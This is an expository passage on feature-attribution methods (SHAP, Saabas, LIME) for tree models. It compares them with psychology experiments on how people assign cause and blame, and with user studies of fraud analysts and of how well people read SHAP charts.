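When three events contribute to an outcome, people don't always give the most credit to the least likely one. In *Plural Causes*, Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026) analysed answers from 356 people about a game with three boxes, in which the chances of drawing a coloured ball were 5, 50 and 95 per cent. A player needed at least two coloured balls to win, and drew three. People rated the ball from the 50 per cent box highest as a cause of the win, and their ratings of the other two didn't differ significantly.

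If we treat the win as an output of 100, the baseline is 50. The Shapley values are 24.5 for the rarest ball, 23.4 for the middle one and 2.0 for the most common. They rank the rarest ball slightly too high and place it far above the most common one, although people rated those two about the same.

Konuk and colleagues also asked people whether the player won because of a particular pair of balls. People rated the pair of the middle and most common balls highest. They can't have reached these ratings by just adding or averaging their ratings of single balls, because they rated the rarest ball on its own no lower than the most common one. Analysts add SHAP values to credit a group of features. Doing so here would put the rarest and middle balls first, with about 48 points, and give the pair that people rated highest only about 25.

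Psychologists still disagree about how people make these judgements. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) tested a more realistic situation in which some causes acted through others. A new model that also specified the mental steps involved matched the leading models.

### Blame in teams

People consider more than rarity when they judge members of a team. A member's complement is a teammate whose success is also needed, and a substitute is a teammate who could have succeeded instead. In three experiments, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, found that people blame a member more if the member's complement succeeded than if the member's substitute did.

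For example, suppose a team wins if Ann succeeds and at least one of Bob and Cal does. When only Ann succeeds, the team would have won if Bob had succeeded too. When only Cal succeeds, Bob's success would have made no difference, because the team can't win without Ann. If each has an even chance of success and a win is worth 100 points, Bob's Shapley value is −29.2 in the first case and −4.2 in the second. People also blame Bob more in the first case. A tree that tested Bob first would give him a Saabas value of −12.5 in both cases, while one that tested Ann first and Bob second would give him −25 in the first case and 0 in the second.

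*Attributing Responsibility* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2013) points out that people sometimes hold individuals responsible even when their contribution made no difference. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) notes that cases with more than enough causes are common when several people act together. In the OR example, neither symptom made a difference given the other, yet each has a positive Shapley value. The symptom lower in the tree has a Saabas value of zero.

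### Does order matter to people?

In 1997, the psychologist Barbara Spellman proposed that people judge someone's contribution to an outcome by how much it changed the probability of that outcome when it happened. This is the path method applied to events in time instead of splits in a tree. Quillien and Lucas mention, for example, that people say a last-second shot caused a basketball team's victory, although earlier baskets counted just as much towards the score.

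In *When contributions make a difference*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) studied teams whose members took turns. People gave the last player less credit or blame if the team's result was already certain. A path attribution has the same pattern, since it gives 0 to a feature tested after the output is certain.

But two of their findings don't fit. People reduced the last player's credit or blame only if that player knew that the result was certain. And even when the result was certain, people distinguished between good and bad performances, whereas a path attribution would give 0 to both. Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest that people also consider whether a contribution would have mattered if things had gone somewhat differently, which is closer to averaging over orders than to following a single order.

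The most relevant evidence for decision trees comes from an earlier report, *Rational order effects in responsibility attributions* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and colleagues, 2011), which found that the order effect did not occur when people experienced events in a different order from the one in which they happened. So people were responding to the real order of events and what the players knew, not just to the order in which they learned the facts.

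The order of tests in a decision tree usually doesn't reflect a real sequence of events. Software may test for fever before cough, but that doesn't mean the patient developed the fever first. These experiments therefore give little support to path attributions for ordinary trees. They would give more support to a method that uses a real sequence of events, such as asymmetric Shapley values with the orderings restricted to match it.

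The order in which people hear about events can also affect how they assign responsibility. An experiment on *story order in attribution of moral responsibility*, with 42 children, 42 adolescents and 42 adults, told events either in story order or backwards and found the predicted difference in all three groups. A diagram that leads readers down a tree might influence them in a similar way, which would be a reason to be careful with the diagram but wouldn't show that its order divides the credit correctly.

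### Cause, blame and fair pay

These experiments tested three different questions, so the answer to one doesn't settle the others. Someone who pays a musician who contributed nothing may think that everyone in a group deserves something, but that reason doesn't apply to a symptom. In the Mechanical Turk studies, people gave no credit to the headache that had no effect on the sickness score. The failures of missingness in the money experiments may therefore reflect people's views about fairness more than how they explain outcomes.

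Blame depends on what people knew and intended, but a model's features have no knowledge or intentions. Blame also need not match contribution. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) warns that using Shapley values to assign blame can put the most on whoever contributed the most to a shared task, which may conflict with people's intuitions.

Judgements of cause seem closest to the purpose of an attribution, but moral rules affect them too. Icard and colleagues describe a study in which a receptionist runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one. Participants learned that assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors were not allowed to but always did. They tended to say the professor caused the problem. A Shapley value calculated from those frequencies would give more credit to the assistant, whose action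 was rarer.

Causal ratings also don't have to add up to a fixed total. A participant can fully agree both that the green ball caused the win and that the blue one did. We can therefore compare the direction of these ratings with that of attributions, but we can't use the ratings to decide whether 91 points are better divided into 85.5 and 5.5 or into 81 and 10.

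## Studies of professionals using the explanations

Participants in the credit-division studies only had to divide the credit. A fraud analyst has to approve or decline an order, and may not care how the explanation divides the credit as long as it helps to catch fraud. An attribution can therefore be judged by at least three standards: whether it matches how people would divide the credit themselves, whether people understand what its numbers mean, and whether it helps them make better decisions.

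### Three analysts and 1,300 orders

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, compared Saabas values, SHAP values and LIME by showing them to fraud analysts. The analysts worked on orders from an online retailer that uses a type of random forest to score each order's fraud risk. Analysts check the orders with middling scores, where the model is least certain.

Three professional analysts, all experienced users of the system, reviewed 1,300 past orders in three stages. For 200 orders they saw only the data, such as addresses and payment history. For another 200 they also saw the model's score. For the last 900 they saw the data, the score and an explanation, with 300 explanations from each of three methods. All the explanations used the same layout, which listed the six features (out of 111) with the largest attributions, in red if they raised the risk and green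 if they lowered it. Half of the orders were fraudulent, so approving every order would have been right half of the time.

| Information shown | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and Saabas | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
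| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

Analysts were most accurate and slowest when they saw only the data. Adding the score made them about 25 per cent faster (p < 0.01) but 11 points less accurate (p = 0.08). With any of the three explanations, they were significantly faster than with the data alone and somewhat more accurate than with the score alone, though the difference in accuracy was not significant. Jesus and colleagues counted any p-value below 0.10 as significant, which is laxer than the usual 0.05. They used chi-squared tests for accuracy and rank-based tests for time, and corrected for the number of comparisons.

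SHAP and Saabas values barely differed in their effects. Analysts decided 2.7 seconds faster with Saabas values, a difference significant at the 0.10 level but not at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.091). They were 3.2 percentage points more accurate with SHAP values, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference runs from about −5 to +11 points. A study would need about 3,700 decisions per method, instead of 300, to reliably detect a true difference of that size.

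The explanations themselves differed much more. On average, only 53 per cent of the features in a SHAP explanation, or about three of the six, also appeared in the Saabas explanation of the same order. One might expect closer agreement from Loecher's and Weyders's results on random forests, where the two methods gave similar values or rankings.

After each explanation, the analysts rated whether it covered the relevant information, helped them decide faster and was useful. Saabas values got the most positive answers, especially on usefulness, but their ratings did not differ significantly from SHAP's. LIME was rated significantly worse than both at helping analysts decide faster. Its explanations were also the most repetitive, using only 34 of the 111 features over the experiment, compared with 89 for SHAP and 107 for Saabas.

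Jesus and colleagues also measured how often pairs of analysts made the same decision on a shared set of orders. The analysts agreed 85 per cent of the time with LIME, 69 per cent with Saabas values and 64 per cent with SHAP. These percentages are consistent with only 13 shared orders per method, which would give 39 pairs of decisions to compare. Saabas values would then have only two more matching pairs than SHAP.

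The advantage of seeing only the data is also less certain than it looks. The published rates imply that 46 per cent of the decisions in the data-only stage concerned fraudulent orders, against 53 per cent in the score-only stage. The analysts approved at least three quarters of the orders in both stages, so more fraud in a batch tended to lower their accuracy. If half of the orders in each stage had been fraudulent, the same rates would give accuracies of 60 and 53 per cent, a gap of 7 points instead of 11. The data-only stage always came first, so some of the later gains in speed may come from practice.

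### The same analysts at the real fraud rate

Several of the same researchers then took part in a second experiment with the same retailer, model and three analysts. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, argued that the earlier design differed too much from the analysts' real work. They made these changes:

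- They kept the real fraud rate among reviewed orders, 15 per cent, instead of raising it to 50.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Each such escalation added 600 seconds to the decision time, and counted as correct.
- They measured the money lost through wrong decisions as well as accuracy.
- Analysts reviewed 500 orders under each condition.
- Two new conditions used fake explanations. One listed random features and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

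Percent dollar regret measures the money lost to wrong decisions as a share of what the retailer would earn from perfect ones. It includes future business, so approving a legitimate \$100 order is worth \$400. Declining that order costs only \$80, because the customer may pay another way or come back later. Approving a fraudulent \$100 order costs \$300.

| Information shown | Dollar regret | Accuracy | Average time | Escalated |
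|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 2.2% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 3.2% |
| Data, score and Saabas | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 2.8% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 2.6% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 1.2% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 1.6% |

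This time the score made analysts faster (p = 0.0001) and more accurate (p = 0.03), but did not significantly reduce the regret. They took 28 seconds less on average, mostly because they escalated less often. Escalations account for about 35 seconds of the average with data only and 13 seconds of the average with the score.

Explanations did not significantly improve any measure of correctness compared with the score alone. Analysts took about 16 seconds longer with SHAP values (p = 0.01) and 14 seconds longer with Saabas values (p = 0.03). SHAP, Saabas and LIME did not differ significantly from one another on any measure. The fake explanations also led to similar regret and accuracy.

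The analysts noticed that the fake explanations were worse, and rated the information much lower when they saw them. They also felt more confident with the real ones. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2023), a longer version of the paper, analysts said they were sure of their decision 24 per cent of the time with the score alone, 27 per cent with SHAP, 33 per cent with Saabas values and 36 per cent with LIME. The increase was significant for Saabas values and LIME but not for SHAP. LIME made analysts most confident but also had the highest regret, though the difference in regret was not significant.

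The analysts saw the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP first among the explanations and the fake explanations last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that by the end the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations that didn't help. The fixed order therefore makes it hard to interpret differences in the analysts' speed between methods.

### Why the two experiments reached different conclusions

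Neither Jesus and colleagues nor Amarasinghe and colleagues found reliable evidence that explanations make these analysts more accurate. Amarasinghe and colleagues nevertheless describe their conclusion as drastically different from the earlier one. They write that the earlier team found a statistically significant increase in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the increase over the score alone was not significant.

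The effect of the score changed most, lowering accuracy in the earlier experiment and raising it in the later one. The fraud rate is a likely reason, since analysts who expect little fraud may judge badly when half of the orders are fraudulent.

Which explanation gives the highest accuracy also depends on the fraud rate. If analysts caught fraud and declined legitimate orders at the same rates as in the earlier experiment, but 15 per cent of orders were fraudulent, their accuracy would be 77.0 per cent with the data alone, 78.1 with Saabas values, 79.5 with SHAP and 80.5 with LIME. Analysts would then be least accurate with only the data, whereas in the experiment they were most accurate with it.

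Accuracy is also a poor guide at the real fraud rate. An analyst who approved every order would be right 85 per cent of the time, more often than analysts were under any condition in the experiment. But if all orders had the same value, approving every one would produce a regret of about 13 per cent, worse than any result in the table.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also criticise a more favourable 2018 study of SHAP by Scott Lundberg and others. Five anaesthetists used recorded data from operations to judge the risk that a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. They did better with a model's prediction and its SHAP explanation than with neither. But they were not tested with the prediction alone, so the improvement may have come entirely from the prediction.

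### Eight versions of the Shapley value

If SHAP and Saabas values lead to similar decisions, the choice of value function might also make little difference. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they fill in unknown features. Thirty-seven people, five of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions about cases from five datasets, including credit applications, pregnancies and card payments. Each person saw several versions in random order, as well as cases with no explanation. The screen showed the model's score, a chart of the four largest attributions and short sentences based on them.

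The table gives odds ratios for six of the versions. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means the same odds as with no explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average across explanations, and a value of 1.52 would raise a 50 per cent chance of a "clear" rating to 60 per cent.

| How unknown features are filled in | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of a background dataset (interventional) | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
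| Each feature drawn separately from the data | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Cases similar on the known features (conditional) | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| The average of each feature | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Zeros | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Cases with a chosen range of model outputs | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

No version significantly changed accuracy, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate effects. For the version that people found clearest, the 95 per cent interval for accuracy is about 0.8 to 1.7. The conditional version raised confidence the most but did not significantly change accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The worry is reasonable, but higher confidence without higher accuracy does not by itself show that people followed more of the model's mistakes.

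The researchers also checked whether standard computational measures, including tests that hide features, predict what people think of an explanation. None of these measures was associated with higher clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrate the credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence, though researchers often assume that short explanations are easier to use.

Participants saw approximate Shapley values, which a neural network estimated to save time. For the conditional version, the network's top feature matched that of a slower, more careful estimate only 63 per cent of the time. Some of the differences between versions may therefore come from the approximation. The experiment left out Saabas values and path-dependent TreeSHAP, so it provides little evidence for choosing between them.

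### Can people read the charts?

A rating of "clear" doesn't mean that the reader has understood. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, gave 546 members of the public a quiz on SHAP charts that explained predictions of house prices. All had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers compared three kinds of chart:

- a bar chart, with one bar per feature;
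- a waterfall plot, in which each bar starts where the last one ended, so that the bars lead from the baseline to the prediction;
- a force plot, which lines up the positive and negative attributions so that they seem to push against each other.

People understood bar charts and waterfall plots about equally well, even though waterfall plots are designed to show that attributions add up. In the first of two experiments, with 267 people, they understood force plots less well. In the second, with 279 people, redesigning the waterfall and force plots did not significantly improve understanding.

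Most people could pick out the most important features. In the fitted statistical model, a typical participant with a bar chart would answer about 87 per cent of these questions correctly, but only about 44 per cent of questions on positive and negative effects and 49 per cent of those on adding attributions together. People who said they knew more about AI found the charts more informative but scored slightly lower.

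Participants made their most serious mistake when asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. A SHAP value doesn't contain this information, but 91 per cent of participants inferred a rise or a fall. Kumar and colleagues had warned about this misreading. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people relied on common sense, assuming, for example, that more crime must lower house prices. The same bar chart drawn from Saabas values would encourage the same mistake.

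In a 2026 study of advice on running industrial equipment, *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, experts consistently skipped the detailed attributions and went straight to the recommendation. One reviewer with no background in SHAP couldn't follow the section on what the values mean. The researchers removed the raw values and put a one-sentence recommendation first.

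### When explanations disagree

Data scientists are better equipped to choose between methods, but they often have no settled way to do so. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use attributions in their work. Twenty-two almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 have often found that the results disagree.

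Almost none of the 25 professionals worry about differences in the numbers, since 24 of them think values from different methods aren't directly comparable. They check whether the top features, their ranking and their signs match. By this standard, SHAP and Saabas values don't match for the patient with both symptoms in Model B, or for many of the fraud analysts' orders.

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from industry and universities pairs of conflicting explanations of a neural network's predictions, and asked which they would rely on. Saabas values were not an option, since they apply only to trees. When KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for any model, was one of the two, people chose it 66.7 per cent of the time. The reasons they gave for choosing a method were mostly of three kinds:

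- the method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33 per cent);
- its explanation matched their intuition (32 per cent);
- LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tables of data (23 per cent).

Some practitioners may therefore choose SHAP because of the axioms, before they have looked at the explanation. Data scientists who instead choose the explanation that fits their intuition can miss a problem in the model, because when a model relies on something it shouldn't, an accurate explanation may look wrong.

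Fourteen participants said they encounter such disagreements in their own work. Half of them use personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best documentation. Another 36 per cent described no clear way of deciding, and only 14 per cent suggested measuring which explanation is more faithful to the model.

### Matching, understanding and deciding

In the credit-division studies, people's most common answers matched SHAP values more often than Saabas values, but fraud analysts made about equally good decisions with either. This comparison is rough because the people and models were different. Still, a match might not help, because an explanation can improve a decision only if it gives people something they didn't know or would have overlooked. If an expert would have divided the credit the same way, the explanation may only confirm what the expert already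 thinks.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses this idea to reanalyse two experiments in which people judged texts with help from AI. Explanations reliably improved decisions when people had to spot deceptive writing. They helped little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, because they added hardly any useful information to what people already had. So even if a method didn't help fraud analysts, it could still help people with a different task.

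Liking an explanation also doesn't necessarily change people's decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed explanations of the AI's advice and spent more time looking at them, but the explanations did not significantly change how much of the advice they accepted or how confident they were.

People can also benefit from an explanation without understanding it. A list of six features could lead an analyst to check a suspicious address, even if the analyst doesn't know what a baseline is or how the method divides credit. For this purpose, which features are listed matters far more than their exact values. If an analyst checks both the fever and the cough because both are listed, knowing whether the split was 30 and 30 or 20 and 40 adds nothing.

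An attribution that doesn't help analysts catch fraud may still describe the model correctly. The analysts had to judge the order, and even a perfect account of how the model scored it might not reveal whether the customer was honest. The exact division of credit could matter much more to a developer looking for errors in the model, but the experiments with fraud analysts did not test this.
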